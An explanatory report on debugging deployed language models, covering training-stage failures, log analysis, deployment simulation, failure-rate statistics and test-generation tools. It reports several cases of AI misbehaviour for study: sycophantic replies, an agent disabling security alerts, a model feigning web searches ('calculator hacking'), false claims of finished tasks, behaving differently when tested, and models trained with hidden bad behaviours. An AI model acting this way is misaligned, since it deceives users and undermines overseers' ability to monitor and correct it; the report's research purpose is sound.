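# Debugging language models after deployment: finding the causes of harmful biases and severe failures, and repairing them

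## What it means to debug a language model

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do agents, which are systems that let a model use tools to do things like search the web, edit files or issue refunds. Debugging a language model means finding out why a model that people already use does something its developers did not want, and then changing the model so that it stops. In this report, a failure can be a hiring assistant rating one group of applicants slightly below another, a chatbot flattering a user into a bad decision, or an agent deleting records that nobody asked it to touch.

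The term "debugging" comes from ordinary programming, where it follows a settled routine. An engineer reproduces the reported fault, traces it to the line that causes it, rewrites that line and runs the tests. In *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging*, a paper from IBM Research, Shbita, Gentile and colleagues (2026) argue that this routine falls short for language models because their outputs are probabilistic, their workings are opaque, and many tasks have no single right answer to test against.

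### Why there is no line to fix

The code that runs a language model is short. It multiplies and adds numbers, and nothing in it concerns job applicants or refunds. The output depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no single weight stands for a rule that an engineer could read and correct.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the arithmetic a language model uses to generate text. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token. These lists are the model's activations, its internal representation of the text so far. The last layer's list for the last token is h. Each token t in the vocabulary has its own fixed list of weights, w(t). The program scores t as the next token by computing w(t) · h, which means multiplying the two lists entry by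 entry and adding the results. It converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Because of that draw, the same question can get two different answers. An engineer can switch off the draw by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the program always takes the highest-scoring token, but the outputs may still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines reported sending one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 responses. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

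The cause was the load on the server. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total, which is enough to change the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. When the engineers forced a fixed order of addition, all 1,000 answers matched, though this increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds in a speed test on a smaller model. The effect can also occur in newer serving software. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt whose temperature-zero answer changed at the 58th token when it ran in a batch of eight, but not in batches of 32 or 128. This single example doesn't show how often such changes happen.

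In an agent, a small difference of this kind can grow. In Hydari and Iqbal's example of a customer-support agent, a different token may turn "check the account" into "escalate to a human", and each later step builds on the result. Databases and web pages also change between runs. A failure may therefore not recur on a second try, and its absence is only weak evidence that the problem is gone.

Language models are also difficult to debug, and especially to repair, because they use one set of weights for every task. In ordinary software, the function that issues refunds is separate from the one that greets customers, but in a language model a change made for one purpose can alter behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes an extreme case in which training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure computer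 code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated areas. Even a correction can cause a regression, in which the model gets something wrong that it got right before the change.

### How a model is made, and where failures enter

Developers make a model in stages. Most companies keep the details private, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage of their model, so it is a good example.

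Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. In an example from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the model predicts "the" after "to be or not to", and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make "be" more likely and "the" less likely. Skews and gaps in the text can therefore affect the model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that even the way the text portrays AI systems can affect how well the finished model behaves.

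A pretrained model continues text but does not yet make a good assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it to imitate example responses; the recipe that *Alignment Pretraining* took from Olmo 3 uses 2.1 million of them. Failures can enter at this stage through patterns that nobody meant to teach. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found a clear example in Tülu 3, another model with public training data. About 250 of its 940,000 or so training examples reject questions with a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The trained model also denied true premises in questions of the same form, replying that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. These false denials became less common when Murray and colleagues retrained models with fewer of these examples, or added examples that accept true premises.

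The next stage is preference training, usually with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the accepted response over the rejected one in each pair of responses to the same prompt. The recipe above uses 150,000 pairs. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, found a harmful behaviour that emerged during this stage in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, although nobody had tampered with the data.

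In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct, or from human ratings. If the reward measures the wrong thing, the model learns the wrong behaviour. As examples, CSET cites the April 2025 ChatGPT update, which made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update, and the odd fondness for goblins that GPT models had acquired by April 2026.

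Finally, the cause can lie outside the weights. Companies usually begin every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see. The chatbot Grok at one point kept bringing up a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa, which CSET attributes to sabotage of its system prompt. Developers can fix this kind of failure by editing the prompt, without retraining the model.

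Later training stages do not reliably remove behavior learned in earlier ones. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, many prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of the responses call software that the finished model cannot use. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions, the model's reliance on this software rose by half, and it invented results. This behavior persisted through both preference training and reinforcement learning on mathematics. A failure that developers notice after one stage may therefore have come from an earlier one.

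### Biases and severe errors

A bias affects many decisions slightly, so people can detect it only by comparing many cases. Suppose a hiring model recommends 52% of one group for interview and 50% of another, equally qualified group. No single decision would look wrong, and a tester comparing two separate samples would need about 10,000 applications from each group to distinguish the gap from chance by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference).

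A severe error, by contrast, is rare and obvious to anyone who sees it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* cites ChatGPT encouraging self-mutilation and Gemini telling a user to die. Suppose something like this happens once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 ordinary conversations will miss it about nine times in ten, but a product with a million conversations a day will produce it about ten times a day. A somewhat larger sample hardly helps. The tester has to search for inputs that provoke the error or watch real use, where some failures appear for the first time, as Sheahan (2026) points out in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*.

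Flattery is hard to classify as either a harmful bias or a severe failure. It is common, and one flattering reply may look merely polite, but some individual replies do harm that any reader would recognise.

Both kinds of test produce more text than people can read, so developers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades each output against a written standard and returns a verdict or a score. Murray and colleagues used a judge that scored outputs from 0 to 100, where a score above 70 meant a failure that a user would plainly find unwarranted. Under one standard, which covered wrongly contradicting the user, a reply that cast doubt on a scholar's source material scored 31, and a reply that dismissed a question about a Chinese veterans' law as a "fabricated jailbreak attempt" scored 91.

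Judges make mistakes too, and these can look like mistakes by the model being tested. Shbita and colleagues suspected this when several models failed on the same part of a question-answering benchmark. They re-examined the reference answers, adjusted the judge to agree more closely with human experts, dropped unreliable measures and added more judges. The correctness score of one IBM model rose from 0.74 to 0.90, so much of its apparent failure had come from errors in the evaluation.

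### The loop of the work

Debugging a language model is a cycle of detecting a failure, reproducing it, finding its trigger, finding its cause, repairing it, and testing again. Shbita and colleagues describe much the same cycle in four phases. *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs*, which describes Microsoft's AdaTest tool, takes its version directly from software testing. Several of these steps mean something different for a language model than for ordinary software.

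Reproducing a language model's failure means estimating how often it occurs. Murray and colleagues took the prompts that had produced the worst behaviour, reworded each in 20 ways and ran every version 100 times. In most of their experiments, the failure recurred in tens of percent of the runs, which is about as reliable as reproduction gets with these systems. Reproduction also requires good records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) notes that a replay may depend on the model version, the settings, the random seed, the documents the system retrieved and the state of its tools. The full text that the model received is usually lost after the request unless somebody logged it.

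The trigger is the feature of an input that makes the failure more likely, and it is easy to confuse with the cause. For Tülu 3's denials, the trigger was questions of the form "When did X invent Y?", and the cause was a small set of training examples. Someone who knows only the trigger can block or rephrase such questions, but knowing the cause makes it possible to change what the model learned.

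A case from Shbita and colleagues covers the whole debugging loop. An IBM model was poor at filling gaps in computer code, and got single missing lines right on the first attempt only 15% of the time. The team read the errors and saw that the code was mostly right but the indentation was wrong. They traced this to the training data, where programs had been cut at logical boundaries, so the missing middle part rarely contained any indentation to learn from. They cut the programs at random points instead, retrained, and measured 72%. The two scores are not perfectly comparable, because the 15% is for the chat version of the model and the retraining started from the base version. Code is also easy to test by running it, while few harmful behaviours have a test like that.

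A true repair removes the failure, replaces it with the right behaviour and leaves other behaviour unchanged. Retesting has to check all three with new inputs, because a model trained on the old inputs may pass on those and still fail on similar ones.

### What each level of access allows

How much of the debugging loop someone can complete depends on what they have access to. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts the available techniques by the access each one requires. For debugging, the main levels are outputs only, the weights, and the training data together with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save during training.

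Anyone who can send inputs and read outputs can detect a failure, measure its rate and narrow down its trigger. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors can query an AI system repeatedly, which they could hardly do with a human employer. Repeated queries are most of what they need for a discrimination test, which compares decisions on applications that differ in one detail. But outputs alone do not show whether a behavior comes from the model or from the filters around it, and Casper and colleagues warn that a system can satisfy simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased. A company that builds on someone else's model is slightly better off because it also has the logs, the system prompt and the records of tool use.

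A developer who has the weights can read the activations, alter them, and train the model further. Activations are lists of numbers, so another list of the same length defines a direction among them, and some directions correspond to concepts that people can name. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to find such a direction, v, which is to run the model on pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as honest and dishonest responses, and subtract one set of activations from the other. Steering changes the activations h to h + a·v while the model runs, where a positive number a strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. At the final layer, this shifts the score of each token t by a times w(t) · v. Developers usually steer at an earlier layer, and the remaining layers then transform the change in ways that are harder to predict. A sparse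 autoencoder splits activations into many directions, called latents, so developers don't have to guess in advance which concept to look for.

Access to a model's internals does not always help an investigator find out what is wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to have hidden bad behaviours and had an AI investigator try to identify them. With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue and needed no access to activations, but fell to 22.3% with steering towards honesty. The investigator often made little use of the internal tools or could not separate the useful information in their results from the rest, and a stronger investigator might do better. It also only had to name the behaviour, and outputs alone soon become insufficient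 for explaining where a behaviour comes from.

With checkpoints, researchers can compare the model before and after each stage, which is how Goodfire traced the OLMo 2 behaviour to preference training. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe an OpenAI method that compares activations before and after a problematic round of fine-tuning. With the training data, researchers can test a cause most directly by removing the suspect examples, training again and checking whether the failure goes away. How long that test takes depends on the stage. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on pretraining and its follow-up stages for the larger Olmo 3 model, using up to 1,024 processors, and about nine days on everything after. A well-funded team could repeat the later stages, but hardly anyone will repeat pretraining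 to test a tentative explanation.

People harmed by a failure seldom have any of this. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can trace the behaviour to corrupted training examples. The firm can use its logs to rule out the documents the assistant retrieved as the cause. The regulator has only transcripts and a version number, and the provider has already updated the model by the time the regulator starts asking questions.

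## Detecting a failure in real use and estimating how often it happens

Developers usually learn of a failure from a user's complaint, an employee who runs into it at work, an automated scan of conversations, or an incident report written after the model has done damage. Only the scan can also give a failure rate, because the other three leave out the conversations in which nothing went wrong.

### Where the first report comes from

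User complaints are often right but hard to interpret. In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began to report worse answers. Anthropic admits in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that it could not at first distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. The cause was three separate bugs in the systems that serve the model. Anthropic's engineers explained that each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints did not point to any one cause (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). Anthropic's own tests had also missed the problem, which the company attributes partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). It adds that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

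Something similar happened the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about the company's coding agent and two related products to three separate changes, all resolved by April 20, 2026. By then some users had cancelled their subscriptions, and others told Fortune (2026) or posted online that they felt "gaslit". In both episodes, a team that stopped after finding one fault would have fixed only part of the problem.

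Users don't report some failures because they don't recognize them. A person who enjoys flattery, such as that produced by the April 2025 ChatGPT update, may not see it as a fault. A rejected job applicant sees only their own result and can't compare it with how the model treated other applicants. Someone who believes an invented fact doesn't know there is anything to report.

Employees know better than most users what the model should do, and they can look up the full record of a conversation. But they use the model for their own work, so a staff of programmers will seldom see how it answers a parent's medical question. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI cautions that findings from internal use may not apply to other settings, because that use reflects its researchers' workflows.

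Automated scans reach conversations that nobody reported. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now monitors its frontier models across most internal and external uses. A monitor can still miss misbehaviour, and when a safeguard blocks an action, nobody sees what the model would have done next. Users and tasks also change from month to month, so a rise in flags does not necessarily mean the model got worse.

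Incident reports have the most detail. In one case OpenAI published, an agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as also covering monitoring notifications. A report like this gives investigators a specific run to examine, but it exists only if someone noticed the failure and thought it serious enough to write up.

### Analysing logs without reading them

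People tell chatbots private things, which makes it hard for a company to search its logs for failures. Anthropic built *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) to let analysts see patterns across millions of conversations without reading them. A language model first answers a few set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Clio turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and groups neighbouring answers into clusters with the standard k-means algorithm. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics down to thousands of narrow ones. Analysts browse the result as a map, which they can colour by another property, such as the share of conversations in which Claude refused to help. Processing 100,000 conversations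 cost about $49.

Clio has several safeguards to keep private details out of its results. The models that write the summaries are instructed to omit them, and Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. Another model then reads the remaining summaries and removes any that could still identify someone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, describes this last check as a grade from 1 to 5 and gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. When Anthropic ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations, its own audit found no private data in the final clusters. Tamkin and colleagues present these safeguards as tested but without a mathematical guarantee, which they consider difficult to give for free text.

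Clio also put 94% of 19,476 artificial chats with known topics into the right category, compared with 5% expected from random guessing.

Tamkin and colleagues' most useful exercise for debugging was to compare Anthropic's classifiers, which are programs that flag harmful conversations, with a language model that scored the same conversations for how concerning they were. They looked for clusters of conversations where the two disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Nobody had to guess these mistakes in advance, because the clusters came from the data.

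For this kind of safety work, however, Anthropic weakens Clio's privacy protections by switching off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and by letting a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Even without a minimum size, Clio only finds patterns that recur across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say that it is no use for finding a single extreme case and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

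A team can also search more selectively. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. Selecting conversations this way saves effort in finding failures, but it distorts the measured failure rate. If 5% of the suspicious conversations a team picks contain a failure, the rate in ordinary use could be a thousand times lower. To estimate that rate, the team needs to sample at random or correct for how it selected the conversations.

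### Deployment Simulation

A random sample of real conversations gives the failure rate of the model already in use. In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to use such a sample to forecast the rate for a model that it has not released yet. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove anything that identifies the user, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
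2. Have the new model write the next reply, in place of the old model's.
3. Have an automated auditor search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the instructions that an LLM judge will follow for each, and count how often each occurs. These counts are the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same judges on real conversations with the new model and compare.

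The method replaces one reply and does not simulate how the user would have responded to it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

They tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business customers and chats with attached files. The judges looked for 20 kinds of failure. Some were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result.

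Before a release, developers first want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing test for this uses "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this test with the simulation on forbidden content, the only kind of failure the prompts cover, in cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they drew no bad replies from any of the models and so could not show a change. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, to 20 of 27 correct for the simulation and 16 of 27 for the challenging prompts.

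The forecast rates were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 the forecast would typically be about 15 or 7. Some errors were far larger. For one behaviour in GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

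Predicting that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model did about as well overall and took far less compute. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better. Where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11. The method is therefore mainly useful for warning of changes, and a developer gains little from it when the new model behaves much like the old one.

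OpenAI registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, but these did not beat the challenging prompts by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.13). The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The published figures come from the second set, with some later corrections to the comparison data.

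To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release. The model and the conversations matched real use, so any remaining gap came from the simulated setting, such as a web search that worked differently from the live one. These differences in setting accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic setting, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can make the setting more realistic, but they cannot know in advance what users will ask.

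#### Calculator hacking and the limits of the search

Calculator hacking, the behaviour with the 21-fold error, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A user who got the right number would have had little reason to complain. Calculator hacking was the only significant new form of misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in the ChatGPT traffic from these releases.

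When the team later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, the automated auditor found calculator hacking, so the method would have caught it before any user encountered it. The new model produced the behaviour in its own replies, so the old conversations did not need to contain it. But this is a single success with a fairly common behaviour, and Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence that the auditor would find others.

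OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. A new kind of failure must be more common than that to be discovered. The team assumed that its auditor would detect anything that happened at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A failure with a rate of 0.003%, or about 1 in 35,000, would happen 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and fewer than ten times in only one sample in 200. The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found nothing new, so the team could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour with rates above 0.003%, if the auditor is as reliable as they assumed.

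Real conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When GPT-5.2 was asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations. Realistic simulation is harder with agents, because a second model has to invent the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original run and a copy of the code, its responses were taken for the real ones in 49.5% of paired comparisons (a perfect imitation would score 50%). But OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal the test, and that newer models are better at spotting them.

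#### What outsiders can do with public data

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to share their chats. The forecasts were less accurate but still informative. Williams and colleagues put the average error at a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time. Even with these old chats, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about its real rate.

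Estimates from WildChat were much less accurate for the failures most closely linked to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages. Outsiders also can't see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which can show that a false claim was dishonest rather than mistaken. Hiding the chain of thought from the judge raised the average error for dishonest behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but that difference could be due to chance. An independent auditor can therefore roughly estimate how often a chatbot misbehaves, but needs newer and richer data to do the same for an agent.

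### What a clean test can rule out

A team that finds no failures in a sample still has to ask how common the failure could be. Suppose it grades 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and all of them are fine. If the true failure rate is p, and the conversations are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^10,000

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, the team would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. So 3 in 10,000 is the upper limit at 95% confidence. In a product with 10 million conversations a day, a rate at that limit would mean about 3,000 failures a day.

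If a large sample of n conversations contains no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the product fails no more than once a day, the team would need 30 million clean conversations. A single failure among the 10,000 would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic to work out how rare a failure their WildChat sample could reveal. A failure with a true rate of 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once in their 100,000 conversations.

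The calculation assumes the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half, the upper limit doubles to 6 in 10,000.

False alarms cause a different problem. Suppose that a failure occurs in 3 of every 100,000 conversations, and that the judge catches every case but also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a million conversations it will flag 30 real failures and about 1,000 harmless replies. Only 3% of the flags are then genuine, and a team that reported the share of flagged conversations as the failure rate would overstate it about 34 times. The standard correction is

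true rate = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

where s is the share of real failures that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. With failures this rare, a tiny mistake in f swamps the answer, so it is safer to have a person read every flagged conversation and count the real ones.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Most teams can't afford to grade thirty million conversations, but they can learn at lower cost from prompts that came close to producing a failure. A model may answer a dangerous question harmlessly every time a tester asks, and still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering it badly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by sending the same prompt many times and counting the bad replies. For one exact reply, the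 tester can instead calculate the probability in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues forecast how much worse. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

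and write Q(n) for the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Their central assumption is that, for large n, these scores lie on a straight line:

log(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b

Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to the number of prompts expected in real use, and convert the result back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))). The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns. They assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is straight on this scale.

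The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. For example, if the worst prompt in a test of 1,000 produces the failure once in 1,000 replies and the tenth worst once in 10,000, the values of −log p are 6.9 and 9.2, so the factor is 6.9/9.2, or 0.75. Going from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 takes two tenfold steps, which lower −log p from 6.9 to 3.9 and raise p to about 0.02. The worst of 100,000 prompts would produce the failure in about 2% of replies, 20 times as often as the worst one in the test.

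Many small risks can also add up. The probability of at least one failure, when each of n prompts gets one reply, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 10,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, this comes to 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to predict the elicitation probability of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts. Most of the forecasts (72%) were within a factor of ten of the truth, so a minority of very large misses must have raised the average.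 Forecasting too low is the worse mistake for safety, and it happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Those figures are for one exact harmful sentence per substance. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sent prompts to Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 to 500 times each and counted any reply that contained a telltale keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. But with so few replies per prompt, this test could not measure the very small probabilities where a forecast is most useful. The method also worked for failures that no user is trying to cause. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts like those companies write for their own products, and forecast how strongly the worst of them would push the model towards power-seeking and similar answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale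 from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

The forecast assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. This stops being true when attackers learn which prompts work and write more like them, or when ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model. The forecast can then be far too low, because the line was fitted to a mix of prompts that the product no longer receives. Testing on recent real conversations helps, though they can go out of date too. The fit is also fragile because it uses only ten prompts, so one unusual prompt can change the line's slope. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set, but a popular chatbot would require extrapolating much further.

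A newer method estimates how often a model fails on one particular prompt. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, point out that the trend in Jones and colleagues' data may reflect the mix of prompts more than the range of replies a model gives in one situation. They worked with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a variant of it that has lost the tendency to refuse. At each token they blended the scores of the two models:

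α × (original score) + (1 − α) × (variant score)

When α is low, harmful replies are common and a few samples are enough to measure their rate. As α rises towards 1, the original model, they become too rare to count. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the rate falls in a nearly straight line as α rises, so they measured the rate where failures are common and extended the line to α = 1.

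The test used harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The method had to identify which of these the model would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts. It did this as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many replies. It also did better than importance sampling, an older technique that draws replies from the less safe variant and weights each one by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the variant.

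The method needs a second model in which the failure is common. The straight line held for one pair of models and may not hold for others. Both forecasts require a judge that can recognise the failure, so a developer has to know what to look for before estimating how rare it is.

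## Searching for triggering inputs with a person in the loop

Once a team has confirmed a failure and estimated its rate, it can look for the trigger, usually starting from a single bad output. A person can do this by hand, but language models can now write most of the test inputs, and in some tools they also choose what to test next and judge the results.

### From one bad output to a trigger

In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) watched researchers test a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative. One researcher noticed that it labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that the happy first half outweighed the unhappy second half.

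The tester can check such a guess by changing one feature at a time, such as replacing the wedding with something neutral, putting the bad news first, or splitting the sentence at "but". If only replacing the wedding turns the label negative, the happy news is part of the trigger. Changing two features at once would leave it unclear which one mattered. Both the variants that still fail and those that pass are worth keeping, because they show what the triggering inputs have in common and which changes stop the failure.

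A very small change to an input can cause an error. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes a commercial classifier that correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but "I really like this place" as neutral.

Because a chatbot's answers vary, each variant needs several runs. Suppose the original prompt produces the failure in 30% of replies. If a change to the prompt made no difference, there would be only a 4% chance of getting nine good replies in a row, so that result is fair evidence that the change matters. For a failure that occurs in 5% of replies, similar evidence takes about 60 good replies in a row. A tester who tries 20 useless changes this way has a better than even chance that at least one will seem to prevent the failure, so promising variants are worth running again.

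When the feature that changes is an applicant's name or sex, the method produces matched pairs, which researchers use to measure bias in hiring.

### AdaTest

Writing variants by hand is slow, so Ribeiro and Lundberg built AdaTest at Microsoft to divide the work between a language model and a person. The model can quickly write hundreds of tests. Many of them are invalid, but a person can see at a glance which ones are.

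A test in AdaTest is an input with an expectation about the output. The expectation can be that the model gives a certain answer, avoids one, or gives the same answer after a trivial edit to the input, such as adding a full stop. Each test gets a failure score. For example, if a sentiment classifier should not call a neutral statement negative, the score is the probability that the classifier assigns to "negative". AdaTest organizes the tests in a tree of topics and subtopics, like files in folders.

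The person opens a topic that contains a few tests, which the model may all pass, and the inner loop begins:

1. AdaTest picks seven tests from the topic and puts them in a prompt for GPT-3, the language model that writes new tests. It favours tests with high failure scores and places the highest last, where they influence GPT-3 most. It also adds random noise to the scores, skips some tests at random and avoids tests that resemble ones already in the prompt, so that the search does not settle on one phrasing.
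2. GPT-3 writes many more tests of the same kind, typically 25 to 150 per prompt.
3. AdaTest runs them on the model under test and sorts them by failure score.
4. The person reads the top few, accepts the valid ones and sorts them into subtopics. The next round draws on these.

One example started with test statements about identity that Microsoft's commercial classifier handled correctly. The first round turned up "I am a racial minority", which the classifier wrongly labelled negative. It also turned up "I am tired of being silenced", which the person discarded because it really is negative. Immigration became a subtopic that at first had only borderline failures, but the next round found a clear one, "I am an undocumented new hire".

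The tests get harder because each round builds on the strongest failures so far. One user searched for negative remarks that the classifier labeled positive. The classifier's confidence that the remark was positive rose from 0 for "This is not good" to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good", with two intermediate steps.

#### Did it find more failures?

Ribeiro and Lundberg first tested AdaTest with ten people who had a background in machine learning. They compared it with CheckList, an earlier tool in which the tester writes templates with blanks to fill. Each participant had eight minutes per task to find failures in a sentiment classifier or in GPT-2, which suggested the next words of a sentence. Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. On clearly positive sentences, Microsoft reports rates of 2 per minute with AdaTest and 0.3 with CheckList.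 A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest only once, and by a single test.

In a second study, 24 participants with no technical background, half progressive and half conservative, looked for acceptable political statements that a content moderation model would label toxic. They found about 1.5 failures per minute with AdaTest and 0.15 with an interface where they typed every test themselves. But everyone used the typing interface first, so some of the tenfold gain may come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would leave a fourfold gain.

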